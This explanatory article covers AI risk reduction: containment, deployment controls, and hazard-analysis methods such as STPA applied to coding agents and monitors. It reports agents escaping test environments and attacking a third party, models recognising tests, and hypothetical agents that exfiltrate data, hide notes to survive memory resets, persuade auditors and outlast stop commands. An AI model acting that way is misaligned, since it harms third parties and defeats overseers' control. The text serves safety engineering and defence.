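# Reducing the risks of general-purpose AI models: safe design, containment, deployment controls and safety engineering

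## The kinds of measure, and how containment differs from deployment controls

A general-purpose AI model can perform many distinct kinds of task, and companies can build it into many products. Researchers call the most capable ones frontier models. Much of the danger of general-purpose models comes from their breadth. A model that can help a biologist plan an experiment may also help someone plan an attack, and a model that can operate a computer for a user can do damage with it. Developers reduce these risks by shaping what a model learns, keeping it within set boundaries, controlling who may use it and for what, and borrowing methods of analysis from aviation, nuclear power and other industries in which accidents kill people.

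Much of the vocabulary comes from those older industries. ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, publish *Safety aspects* (2014), or Guide 51, for people who write safety standards. It defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, residual risk as the risk that remains after protective measures are in place, and a hazard as any potential source of harm. For software, it is more useful to define a hazard narrowly, as a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions, such as a program holding a password it does not need. ISO and IEC also warn that the public takes "safe" to mean protected from every hazard, and they advise writers to drop the word where it adds nothing, for example by writing "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet". This advice suits AI, where "a safe model" may mean one that refuses harmful requests, one that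 lacks dangerous knowledge, or one that nobody can steal.

### The life of a model

The second International AI Safety Report, a scientific review by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), divides development into six stages. Developers first collect and clean the data. In pre-training, they run that data through the model for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, which sets the model's weights. These are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy of them can run and alter the model. In post-training, developers refine the model with smaller, selected datasets and rewards for desirable outputs, alternating this with testing until they are satisfied with the results. System integration joins the model to other software. GPT-5, for instance, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface,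 content processing and web access. The last two stages are deployment, and then monitoring and updates.

Risk assessments should treat testing and internal use as separate stages, because a model can already do harm in both. Internal deployment means that a company uses its own model, often before any public release. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out that the most advanced systems often go into internal use first, and that outsiders know far less about how companies decide on this than about how they decide on public releases. Many of these models now work as agents, which means that they use tools to carry out tasks over many steps, for example by running code or browsing the web. Better prompts, new tools and further fine-tuning (additional training on a narrower set of examples) can all make a model more capable after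 release, so a judgement about its risk that was right on release day can later become wrong.

### Four families of measure

Safety by design reduces risk by changing the model itself, so less depends on barriers added later. A developer can filter the training data so that the model never learns certain parts of virology, or train the model to refuse harmful requests.

Containment limits unauthorized access to a model or its weights, and limits what a running agent can reach. For example, a developer can store the weights on isolated machines that few employees can use, or run an agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that restricts what a program or agent can affect.

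Deployment controls limit the harm that people do, on purpose or by accident, through permitted use. The developer can use a safeguard classifier, a separate model that checks the main model's inputs and outputs for signs of harm. The developer can also verify who its customers are before giving them access.

Assurance is evidence and argument that the risk is acceptably low. For example, outside experts may spend weeks trying to extract dangerous help from a model and fail, or researchers may inspect its internal computations for signs of deception. This work helps the developer judge whether other measures have lowered the risk enough, but does not lower it directly. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) use the word more strictly, for affirmative evidence that a model capable of serious harm will not cause it. For a model too weak to cause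 such harm, tests that show its weakness are sufficient. At the start of 2025, they knew of no process that gave strong guarantees that a capable large language model would not cause serious harm.

Safety engineering is how a developer chooses among these measures and checks them. The developer finds the hazards, sets a requirement for each, and shows that the system meets those requirements even when parts of it fail. It starts from a risk tolerance, the amount of risk that the developer or a regulator has decided to accept, and uses this to set control targets, the levels of protection that the measures must reach. Installing a classifier just because competitors have one adds a deployment control, but it isn't safety engineering.

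### What separates containment from deployment controls

Containment stops unauthorised access to the model and stops the model from accessing anything it is not authorised to, while deployment controls limit the harm that comes from access the developer has granted.

Anthropic (2023) drew nearly this line in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a public commitment about the conditions under which it would train and release more capable models. The policy separated risks that "arise from merely possessing a powerful AI model" from risks that arise out of its active use. It treated possession as dangerous because someone might steal a model that could help produce weapons of mass destruction, or the model might escape on its own during internal use. Containment Measures addressed the risks of possession, and Deployment Measures addressed the risks of use. The pairing therefore dates back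 at least to September 2023, and Campos and colleagues kept it when they added assurance processes as a third kind of mitigation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) changed the pair to Deployment Standards and Security Standards. The version in force from April 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is built around a safety roadmap and risk reports, with notes on the safety levels in an appendix. "Security" is a narrower term than "containment" because it more readily suggests preventing theft than preventing a model from escaping.

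Containment protects the model's weights and everything outside the agent's assigned workspace. Deployment controls protect the people whom a user might harm with the model's help, and sometimes the user.

Containment and deployment controls also face different opponents. Those who might breach containment include hackers, intelligence services, dishonest employees and possibly the agent itself. Anthropic's 2023 standard for the next generation of models was that non-state attackers should be unlikely to succeed in stealing the weights, and that states should be unable to do so without significant expense. Someone who defeats a deployment control has an account and may be paying for it. This makes screening requests harder than guarding weights in one respect. Access to weights can be limited to a short list of people, but a developer screening requests has to distinguish a toxicologist's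 question from a poisoner's when the two may use the same words.

Containment has to be ready before deployment controls. The 2023 policy required containment before Anthropic trained a model of the relevant level, and required deployment measures only before anyone used that model, inside the company or outside. If tests during training showed the model nearing the next level and the containment for that level did not exist, the company would pause training. If the model had already passed the level, staff would immediately lock down access to the weights, and senior managers would decide whether to delete them. Containment comes first because a thief can benefit from stealing the weights as soon as they exist, whether or not the developer ever sells access. Campos and colleagues write that an aircraft's safety risks begin when it flies, while a loss of control over an AI model could occur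 during training. They recommend that developers do most of their risk management before the final training run begins, partly because robust containment takes a long time to build and partly because a release date creates commercial pressure to cut corners.

Containment and deployment controls usually fail in different ways. Theft of a model's weights is a single event, which the company may not notice and cannot undo because the thief keeps the copy. An agent that escapes may leave traces on other people's machines, and those people may be the first to see them. A deployment control usually fails one conversation at a time, through a jailbreak, an input that makes a model give help it was trained to refuse. Campos and colleagues suggest measuring such failures by the number of jailbroken interactions per month, a measure poorly suited to thefts of the weights. After one jailbreak, the developer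 can patch the weakness and close the account before the next. But in the most severe cases, a single success could be as irreversible as a theft, for example if a user got help with a biological weapon.

### Three cases

If thieves copy the weights of a frontier model and run it on their own hardware, they escape every deployment control, because the classifiers, identity checks, usage logs and account bans all depend on the developer's servers. Only the safety measures built into the model remain, and thieves can remove some of those. Anthropic assumed in 2023 that refusal training "can almost certainly be fine-tuned away" for less than 1% of the original training cost, so it graded models by their underlying knowledge and abilities and ignored their willingness to refuse. Thieves would find it harder to add knowledge that the model never acquired. Bengio and colleagues judge that filtering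 harmful material out of the training data shows promise for making models resist this kind of tampering, including open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model is in the same technical position as the thieves, so Anthropic doubted that a model at its next risk level could pass the required adversarial tests if the company published the weights.

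In the second case, a customer with a valid account uses a model that runs on the developer's servers. The customer splits a harmful project into steps that look innocent one by one and asks for help with each. Containment is intact, because the weights never leave their storage and nobody has entered a system without permission. Guarding the weights better would not change the answers this customer gets. Refusal training, classifiers that see the whole conversation, and monitoring across an account's history can help, but they sometimes fail. Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition that collected over 60,000 successful attacks on production models from seven companies, and Bengio and colleagues list splitting a task into steps among the methods that researchers have shown to work as attacks.

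In the third case, a developer is testing an agent internally and the agent goes beyond its permissions. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that two of its models had done this during capability tests and had hacked another company. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) identifies the target as Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had detected an autonomous attack, and OpenAI acknowledged days later that its own models had carried it out. The same newsletter reports escapes from internal testing at Anthropic. Customer vetting could not have helped, because no customer was involved. A company that plans to introduce containment only at release will have none in place when its own staff first run the agent.

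These incidents also show a weakness in the 2023 policy. Anthropic reasoned then that a model at the next risk level would not itself threaten containment, since it was unlikely to get past even simple measures against stealing its own weights. The containment measures for that level therefore dealt mainly with theft by people. The events of July 2026 show that an agent can cause serious trouble outside its boundary even when its weights have not been stolen. They do not strictly refute Anthropic's reasoning, because breaking out of a test environment and attacking a third party is a different act from stealing one's own weights.

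### Where the line blurs

A malicious employee can pose both deployment and containment risks. Anthropic's 2023 policy counted misuse by internal users as a deployment risk, which would include an employee asking the company's model for help with a cyberattack. If the same employee copies the weights, the risk is one of containment. The policy also listed internal usage logs as a deployment measure, but staff were to monitor them for, among other things, unexpected attempts by AI systems to act in the real world, which is a containment task by the test of permission.

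The distinction between containment and deployment controls is even less clear for agents that customers use. A customer's coding agent may run in a sandbox that comes with the product. Although the sandbox is part of a deployment, it counts as containment because it is meant to stop the agent from reaching things without authorisation. The distinction depends on what the agent was permitted to access in the particular instance. If a user gives an agent access to a mailbox and it sends a defamatory message, the agent has stayed inside its boundary, and preventing the harm was a matter for deployment controls. An agent that finds the mailbox password in a stray file and logs in without permission has broken containment, whether or not the message it sends is harmful.

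The hardest case is distillation, in which someone trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". A customer can copy part of what makes the weights valuable through ordinary, permitted queries. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from leading models, and that distillation can spread advanced capabilities even when the teacher's weights are not public. Securing the stored weights does not prevent this. A developer who wants to stop it must use deployment controls, such as query limits and account checks, for a purpose that otherwise belongs to containment.

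### Other ways of grouping the measures

The boundaries between these kinds of measure are blurred, so it is unsurprising that published classifications disagree. In the largest inventory, *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology extracted 831 mitigations from 13 documents and sorted 98% of them into four categories with 23 subcategories. Operational process took 36% of the mitigations, governance and oversight 30%, transparency and accountability 21%, and technical and security measures only 12%. These shares are weak evidence of which measures matter. Saeri and colleagues warn that frequency of mention need not reflect importance or adoption, and two government documents, one British and one American, supplied 373 of the 831 entries.

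Bengio and colleagues sort technical safeguards into three groups: developing safer models, monitoring and controlling models during use, and tools such as watermarks for monitoring the wider AI ecosystem. They list organisational practices separately. The table shows where seven common measures fall under each scheme. Where a source does not name a measure, its placement is based on that source's definitions.

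| Measure | Campos and colleagues | Saeri and colleagues | Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | No named place | Operational process | Developing safer models |
| Training the model to refuse | Deployment | Technical and security | Developing safer models |
| Guarding weights against theft | Containment | Technical and security | Access control, an organisational practice |
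| Sandboxing an agent | Containment | Technical and security | Monitoring and control |
| Filtering inputs and outputs | Deployment | Technical and security | Monitoring and control |
| Vetting customers | Deployment | Operational process | Access control, an organisational practice |
| Adversarial testing by experts | Risk identification | Operational process | Risk analysis |

The MIT taxonomy suits a regulator or an auditor who wants to check that nothing is missing, but it puts guarding the weights and filtering outputs in one category, although someone who steals the weights can avoid the filter completely. Bengio and colleagues group safeguards by the point at which a developer applies them, and their technical safeguards have no separate entry for weight security. Campos and colleagues group measures by the kind of failure, which makes the three cases above easy to sort, but they place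 safety fine-tuning with the deployment measures, next to filters on the developer's servers. A thief who takes the weights also gets the refusal training and has to remove it, but does not get the filters. That difference is a good reason to keep safety by design as a separate family.

### Which kind to prefer

ISO/IEC Guide 51 ranks the ways to reduce risk in any product. Designers should first make the product inherently safe by changing its design or operation to remove the hazard or reduce the risk. Where this cannot reasonably remove the hazard or reduce the risk enough, they should add guards and protective devices. Information for users comes last and may not substitute for the other two.

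A garden shredder illustrates the order. The manufacturer can make the inlet too narrow for a hand, fit a cover that cuts the motor when someone lifts it, or print a warning in the manual. The narrow inlet works for as long as the machine exists, but owners tape down the switch under the cover, and many never open the manual. More generally, according to the guide, protection built into the product is likely to stay effective, while experience shows that even well-designed guards fail or people get around them, and users may not follow instructions.

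Ziosi and colleagues have tried to arrange AI measures in this order, from training data through the model and the surrounding system to the wider ecosystem. The measures at either end fit fairly well. Filtering the training data is the closest equivalent of the shredder's narrow inlet. The evidence they review suggests that filtering can robustly keep knowledge of a complex scientific field out of a model, but works less well against simpler tendencies such as toxicity. At the other end, the documents that developers publish about a model's uses and limits resemble the shredder's manual. They do not reduce risk by themselves, and their quality varies widely.

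The measures in the middle fit the ranking poorly. Machine unlearning, a set of techniques that try to remove a dangerous capability from a model after training, looks like inherently safe design because it changes the weights. Yet Ziosi and colleagues report that hostile users can easily bring the capability back by prompting or fine-tuning. Refusal training has the same weakness. Both measures are built into the product, but users can defeat them, as with the taped-down switch. The guide's ranking is based on durability, and in most machines whatever is built in is also durable. In AI models, built-in measures may not be, so a developer applying the ranking should focus more on whether a measure survives a determined attacker than on where in the software it sits. Monitoring fits poorly for a different reason. It detects trouble and raises an alarm, which reduces risk only if a person or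 a program acts on it promptly.

Another difficulty is that designing out a danger can make a model less useful. A shredder with a narrow inlet still shreds branches, but a model that knows no virology cannot help a vaccine researcher. The guide allows for this by calling for design measures only as far as they are reasonable. Anthropic's 2023 policy made a similar allowance through tiered access, under which a small group of vetted researchers could use potentially dangerous biological capabilities for work on cancer. In such cases, deployment controls reduce a risk that design could have reduced only by removing the benefit as well.

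Ziosi and colleagues leave security out of their scheme, so it does not rank protection of the weights. In the guide's terms, this protection is a guard, which puts it in second place. The guide's ranking compares different ways of treating the same hazard. It does not set a timetable or order hazards by importance, so second place does not mean that protecting the weights can wait. The design option against theft of a dangerous model is to keep the dangerous knowledge out of the weights. If the developer wants that knowledge in the model, every other measure depends on strong guards on the weights, because a theft removes all the deployment controls at once.

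A developer therefore has to apply the order to each hazard separately, which requires a list of hazards. The procedure in ISO/IEC Guide 51 starts from the product's intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. The maker of a shredder can easily describe both, but a general-purpose model has no single intended use, and according to Ziosi and colleagues most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their models.

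## Finding the hazards and the points where control is needed

Engineers look for hazards repeatedly, as part of a loop. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) describes this loop for a company that has trained a general-purpose model and must decide whether to release it. The safety team looks for risk sources, the paper's term for hazards, and evaluates the risks. Based on this evaluation, the team adopts measures, which may include changes to the model itself. Somebody then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it is not, the team repeats the process or the company withholds the model. The loop continues after release, because monitoring can reveal hazards that everyone missed.

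Gipiškis and colleagues consider deciding whether a risk is acceptable the hardest step, because the decision is moral as well as technical, and they do not want engineers or managers to make it alone. Finding hazards is also difficult, because nobody can know that the search is complete. Formal safety processes are designed on the assumption that people overlook things, so a careful team combines specialists who know the literature and past incidents with checklists of known risk sources. The catalogue by Gipiškis and colleagues can serve as such a checklist, though they warn readers not to treat it as exhaustive.

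AI companies have described looser methods. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) found mentions of workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasting in their safety frameworks, but no systematic way of identifying hazards. A good workshop may well find the worst hazards, but nobody can check afterwards which parts of the system the participants never discussed.

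The team first has to decide what to include in its search for hazards. Ziosi and colleagues point out that this is difficult for general-purpose models, because other companies fine-tune them and build them into products, and there is no standard way to list these dependencies. Every company may therefore miss hazards that arise where one company's work meets another's. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) recommends setting the system boundary to include whatever the designers can at least partly control. The engineers of a nuclear plant, for example, can control whether it releases radioactive material, but not the wind. Similarly, a model developer can control its servers and account rules, but not the staffing of a hospital that buys access. Ziosi and colleagues want the boundary recorded in a risk register, along with the risks, assumptions, methods and later changes.

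### Techniques that start from failures

A checklist contains only hazards that someone has already thought of. Hazard analysis techniques identify possible new hazards from a description of the system, and most of these techniques start from a malfunction in one part.

The American armed forces introduced failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) in the late 1940s. The analyst lists the components and the ways each can fail, then traces the effects of each failure. For a coding agent, one row might give the log collector as the component, "stops recording" as the failure, and "monitor has no logs to read" as the effect.

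Engineers at ICI, a British chemical company, developed the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) in the 1960s. A team divides a plant into sections, states what each section is supposed to do, and uses guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" to consider how it could deviate from that. For "no flow" in a cooling pipe, the team asks what could block the pipe and what would then overheat. A team could apply the same method to an AI agent's outgoing requests. For "more", it would ask what would happen if the agent sent a million of them.

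Engineers at Bell Laboratories devised fault trees in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile. The analyst puts one unwanted event at the top and works backwards, joining causes with AND where all of them must occur and with OR where one is enough. An event tree runs forwards from a single starting event and branches at each safeguard, depending on whether it works. An American study of reactor safety made event trees widely known in 1975. A bow-tie diagram combines the two methods, with causes on the left, one event at the knot, consequences on the right, and barriers drawn across the lines. Oil companies, particularly Shell, made it popular in the 1990s.

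The table sets these beside systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a younger technique that starts from commands instead of failures.

| Technique | What goes in | What comes out | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMEA | Components and the ways each can fail | Failures with their effects, usually ranked | Harm that occurs while every component works |
| HAZOP | A process in sections, each with a stated purpose | Deviations, with causes and follow-up actions | Opponents who adapt; parts with no fixed purpose |
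| Fault tree | One unwanted event | Combinations of failures that would cause it | Gradual change; events that nobody put at the top |
| Event tree | One starting event and the safeguards against it | Possible sequences and how each ends | Trouble with no clear beginning |
| Bow-tie | One central event, its causes and consequences | A picture of the barriers on each side | How a barrier works inside; weaknesses that barriers share |
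| STPA | Losses, and a model of who commands what | Unsafe commands, reasons for them, and requirements | How likely any of it is; anyone left out of the model |

Leveson and Thomas explain why the older techniques miss the same kinds of hazard. Each technique divides the system into parts, or treats an accident as a chain of events, and then combines the results. That works if the parts operate independently, behave the same alone as together, and do not affect one another through feedback. Those assumptions were accurate enough for the electromechanical machines engineers used to build.

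Software can create hazards even when no component fails. A rental car company near the coast of Washington state installed an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. Customers drove onto ferries and switched off their engines, and the device disabled the cars when the ferries moved. The ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. A failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) of the device would not have found this hazard, because the device worked as designed.

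### How STPA works

Leveson (2004) argued in *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk* that an accident model based on failures could not adequately include software errors, complex human decisions or the influence of organisations. STPA follows from a different model, which treats safety as a problem of control. In this model, accidents happen because no person or device keeps the system within safe limits.

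In the first of four steps, the analyst names the losses that the people concerned want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard is again a state of the system, but here it is a state of the whole system that could lead to a loss under the worst outside conditions. "Brake failure" is not a hazard because it is a possible cause of one, and "unsafe flight" is not a hazard because "unsafe" is undefined. Leveson and Thomas advise keeping the list to about seven to ten hazards. The analyst inverts each hazard to get a constraint. For example, if the hazard is that two aircraft fly too close together, the constraint is that they keep a minimum distance apart.

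Next, the analyst draws the control structure, which shows the controllers and the processes they control. A controller can be a person, a team or a program. It sends commands to a process and gets feedback from it. Each controller also has a "process model", which is its representation of the process's current state. Many accidents begin when this model is wrong, as when a pilot thinks the aircraft is climbing but it is descending.

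The analyst then takes every command in the drawing and considers four ways in which it could be unsafe:

- The controller does not give it when it is needed.
- The controller gives it when it does harm.
- It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- It ends too soon or goes on too long.

Finally, the analyst works out why each unsafe command might occur and why a correct command might have no effect. This can uncover causes such as human confusion, flawed assumptions, missing requirements and interactions between systems, as well as faulty software (Thomas, 2020, *STPA Introduction*).

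STPA is a worst-case method throughout. An analyst cannot drop an unsafe command from the list just because a safeguard exists, since the safeguard might fail. For example, an automatic brake's failure to engage on landing stays on the list even if the pilots can brake by hand.

Leveson and Thomas describe the four types as provably complete. This is plausible as logic, but an analysis can still be incomplete, because the analyst may leave out a controller or fail to imagine the circumstances in which a command does harm. They also report that, in a series of comparisons, STPA found every scenario that the older techniques found, and more, at lower cost. They helped to develop the method and cite presentations at MIT's own STPA workshops as evidence, so a cautious reader would want independent comparisons.

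AI complicates the analysis because engineers can't simply read its decision rules, as they can with a conventional automatic controller. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts the method to systems trained by reinforcement learning (training through rewards), notes that the method's steps map clearly onto engineered components but need reinterpretation for a decision policy that a neural network has learned. When a language model is the controller, the analyst can list the commands it can issue but has to treat its reasons for issuing them as largely unknown.

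### A coding agent and the command "stop"

Suppose a software company runs a coding agent that can edit the company's code, run commands and start other programs. A monitor, itself a language model, reads the agent's log and can alert an engineer. Only the engineer can stop the agent. The boundary includes the agent, the monitor, the engineer, the code repository and the servers, but not the internet.

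The company wants to avoid two losses: confidential code leaving the company and its production systems becoming unreliable. One hazard is the agent acting outside its assigned task with working credentials, which could cause either loss. Another is a half-finished change to production systems that nobody is completing, which could make them unreliable. The matching constraints are that the agent must stay within its task, the company must detect and end any departure before a loss occurs, and no change may stay half finished.

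The engineer is at the top of the control structure and commands the agent by assigning it a task, granting it permissions and telling it to stop. The agent commands the repository and the servers by editing files, running programs and deploying code. As feedback, the servers return test results and error messages to the agent, and the agent reports its progress to the engineer. The monitor reads the log and sends alerts to the engineer but issues no commands.

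The drawing already shows two weaknesses. The engineer learns about the agent only from the agent's own report or from a monitor that depends on the log. No line runs from the servers back to the engineer to confirm that a stop has worked, so after pressing the button, the engineer has to assume that the agent is no longer running.

Applying the four types to "stop" gives the following.

| Type | Unsafe case | Hazard it leads to |
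|---|---|---|
| Not given | The agent copies passwords that its task does not need, and the engineer does not stop it | Agent outside its task |
| Given, with harm | The engineer stops a well-behaved agent halfway through moving a customer database | Half-finished change |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The engineer stops the agent after it has begun sending confidential code to an outside server | Agent outside its task |
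| Ended too soon or kept up too long | The engineer lets the agent resume before anyone has removed the extra permissions it gave itself | Agent outside its task |

The last row makes sense only if "stop" is a hold that somebody later lifts, because Leveson and Thomas restrict this type to commands that have a duration. Published analyses of AI systems therefore differ depending on the command they analyse. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) leaves the cell blank for killing one running instance of an agent. Mylius analysed the shutdown of a whole deployment and filled in the cell with a shutdown that lasts too long after staff have finished investigating.

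The next task is to explain a late stop. The reasons lie at different points around the loop:

- The alert is correct and prompt, but the engineer waits for a manager's permission.
- The alert itself is late. Carlucci and colleagues, working from AI companies' public documents, put the delay before human review at about 30 minutes after the interaction ends.
- The engineer gives the command in time, but it goes to the wrong instance, or works only if the agent cooperates in shutting down.
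- The command arrives and the agent ends, but programs that it started earlier go on running.

Some arithmetic then turns the reasons into requirements. The figures here are invented, and a company would have to measure its own. Say that trials show the agent can get from its first out-of-bounds command to an upload in four minutes. The monitor needs one minute to raise an alert, and the engineer on duty opens alerts after ten minutes on average. The typical stop therefore comes seven minutes too late, and urging the engineer to be quicker will not reliably close the gap, least of all at night. The company has to change the design, either by making uploads wait for approval or by giving the monitor the power to pause the agent. If it chooses the pause, it can write three requirements and test each one:

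1. The monitor must pause the agent within two minutes of an out-of-bounds command, whether or not an engineer has responded. Testers plant such commands at random hours and time the pause.
2. A stop must end every program that the agent started and cancel every credential that it holds, and the servers must confirm this to the engineer within 30 seconds. Testers have the agent start a background job and save a password, stop the agent, and then look for the job and try the password.
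3. A stop at any moment must leave production systems either as they were before a change or with the change complete. Testers use a copy of the production systems, stop the agent at several hundred random points during a database move, and inspect the result each time.

The monitor can now issue a command, "pause", so the analyst has to check that command against the four types too. If the monitor pauses harmless work several times a day, engineers will learn to override it without looking, so the company also needs a requirement on false alarms.

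### The same system as a bow-tie

A bow-tie of this system has "the agent acts outside its assigned task" at the knot.

- **On the left**, the causes and the barriers against them: a vague instruction (a task form that states limits), a malicious instruction hidden on a web page (a list of permitted sites), and permissions left over from earlier work (automatic expiry).
- **On the right**, the consequences and the barriers against those: confidential code leaves the company (monitor and stop, limits on outgoing traffic), and harmful code reaches customers (human code review, a way to restore the previous version).

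A manager can understand the bow-tie within a minute and would notice if a consequence had no barrier. But it shows "monitor and stop" as a single barrier, which a reviewer may tick off because the company has bought a monitor and fitted a button. It doesn't show the ten-minute wait, the surviving programs or the missing confirmation within that barrier. A team could sensibly use the bow-tie to see where the barriers are and explain them to others, and use STPA on any barrier that depends on people and programs passing messages in time.

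### What analysts have found in AI systems

Mylius carried out an analysis like the one above during a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI. The system analysed came from a published sketch of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In this system, an agent that may not be trustworthy runs experiments on a company's sensitive code. A weaker but trusted model and a second copy of the agent check its work, a human auditor inspects suspicious results, and software resets the agent's memory between tasks. Mylius focused on one hazard, the agent sending sensitive data outside the company, and traced four unsafe control actions to possible causes.

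In one scenario, staff detect an attempt to send out data but delay the shutdown because the research is urgent, and the security team lacks the authority to insist. In another, the memory reset contains a bug, and nothing checks that the reset worked. In a third, the agent leaves notes to itself in ordinary files, so it can recover its plans even after a successful reset. In a fourth, the agent persuades the auditor, who has to read what it writes, that a malicious result is trustworthy.

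A test of the model's abilities would not have revealed that the security team can be overruled, though an ordinary software test might well have caught the faulty reset. The comparison with the original sketch proves little, because the sketch was never meant to be exhaustive and Mylius grants that other systematic techniques might have found the same causes. The analysis also examined a written design rather than a running system.

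Carlucci and colleagues (from Oxford University and the non-profit SaferAI, with independent researchers) analysed a coding agent inside a generic AI company, which they reconstructed from published safety frameworks, risk reports and laws. They used two related techniques alongside STPA. In one, systems-theoretic early concept analysis, the analyst looks for gaps in a description of how an organisation plans to control something. The public documents named an officer who could authorise temporary internal use of a model before a full audit, but nobody who could restrict a model already in use. The documents also described access rules, command filters and sandboxes in some detail without identifying who keeps their rules up to date. The companies may have such people and not have disclosed them, so these findings apply only to the public record.

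The functional resonance analysis method (FRAM) addresses a different risk, that ordinary variation in people's work can combine to cause an accident even when every control works. Carlucci and colleagues describe several ways this could happen. A company upgrades its agent overnight, but the monitor is still tuned to the old one. A reviewer who reads the agent's explanation alongside its code, however careful, tends to confirm the explanation instead of judging the code independently. Over months, everyone comes to judge the agent's work against its own earlier code and tests.

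A test of the model alone would reveal none of this, because it concerns the people and programs around the model. Carlucci and colleagues had no operating data, so it is unknown whether this happens in practice. They add that other analysts working from the same documents would plausibly draw a different control structure and find different hazards. They consider this normal for qualitative methods, whose benefit is that others can inspect the judgements. FRAM is also limited by its assumption that everyone involved is doing their best under imperfect conditions. An AI agent that was deliberately evading its monitor would break that assumption.

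The closest evidence from a working system comes from a pilot at Google, described by Mylius. Two engineers applied STPA part-time for five months and found defects in the system. Knowing about these defects from the start would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The pilot concerned the reliability of Google's services, not AI, the estimate depends on hindsight, and one of the two people who reported it was Thomas, co-author of the handbook. Even so, ten person-months of part-time work is little for a frontier developer, which weakens the common complaint that the method costs too much.

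The industry's fast pace may be a more serious obstacle than cost. For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), Rismani, Shelby and Smart interviewed 30 industry practitioners about using FMEA and STPA to manage the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The paper concluded that both techniques could suitably structure this work, but that the pace would make them hard to adopt. A follow-up, *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), tried both on the development of text-to-image models, so they can be used beyond agents and sabotage.

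Language models could speed up the analysis. Carlucci and colleagues had one generate about 250 scenarios and used a separate instance to group them into roughly 30 types. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such a tool, treating the language model, the checks on its output and the engineer on call as controllers. The hazards include an unlogged call to the model, a report emailed with unresolved validation errors, and a tampered system description that steers the whole analysis. If a developer uses a model to look for hazards in that same model, whatever the model tends to overlook in its work it may also overlook in the analysis.

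### The objection that only whole systems can be safe

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) draws a more radical conclusion from the same tradition. It responds to the first International AI Safety Report, which concentrated on technical ways of reducing risk. Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, argues that safety belongs to a system of people, software, organisations and aims that act together in a particular setting. A model is one component of that system. It can reliably do what its developers specified while the system around it still causes harm, as happened with the anti-theft devices on the ferries. Dobbe therefore argues that engineers can design safety into a system but not into a model alone, and calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron.

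The first step of STPA is to define losses, a system boundary and hazards, all of which depend on the setting. A model that sometimes gives a wrong drug dose with great confidence is a nuisance in a pub quiz but a danger on a hospital ward. Because the model is the same in both places, inspecting it cannot settle whether it is safe. A general-purpose model is used in thousands of settings, most of which its developer will never see. Calling such a model safe is meaningless without specifying the setting.

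Recent evidence from testing supports Dobbe. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment. When a model can tell the difference, its test results describe how it behaves in a test, which is just one more setting and an unusual one. Dobbe also objects that the first report listed risks without considering how complete the list was or how its writers chose what to include. A systematic hazard analysis would at least leave a record of both.

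The best reply is that requirements on a model are still useful, even though calling it "safe" without qualification means very little. Leveson and Thomas themselves write that controlling a property such as safety requires controlling both the individual components and their interactions. Aviation authorities, for example, certify engines separately from the aircraft that will carry them. The certificate confirms that an engine meets stated requirements under stated conditions. It doesn't guarantee that flights with the engine will be safe, but the aircraft's designers rely on it when they analyse the whole aircraft.

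Some hazards are also present wherever a model is used. If a model can give a novice working instructions for a biological weapon, it has that ability in every application, and so does a copy run by someone who steals the weights. No safety engineer will analyse the thief's system, and only measures built into the model survive a theft. A purely system-level approach would neglect those measures. For widely shared hazards, correcting the model once also takes less work than having every customer build a barrier against the same fault.

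The reply works less well for hazards that depend on local detail, where Dobbe's criticism still holds. A developer can't learn from training a model how tired a hospital's nurses are, or whether anyone reads the alerts. Carlucci and colleagues sensibly argue that analysis of the system should complement tests of the model rather than compete with them. For a developer, this means replacing the claim that a model is safe with narrower claims, each with the conditions under which it holds. A hospital that connects the model to its prescribing software has built a new system, and it needs those conditions to draw its own control structure.

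## Deciding how much risk is acceptable and how strong the controls must be

Once a developer has listed the hazards, it has to decide how much risk to accept, because no set of controls can prevent every accident or stop every attacker. Even a developer that never states a risk tolerance sets one in practice when it stops adding controls and releases the model.

### Limits that regulators set

Campos and colleagues report that the US Federal Aviation Administration requires failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to happen less than once per billion flight hours. One aircraft would have to fly nonstop for 114,155 years to reach a billion hours. The limit covers failures of the aircraft and its systems, not crashes from all causes.

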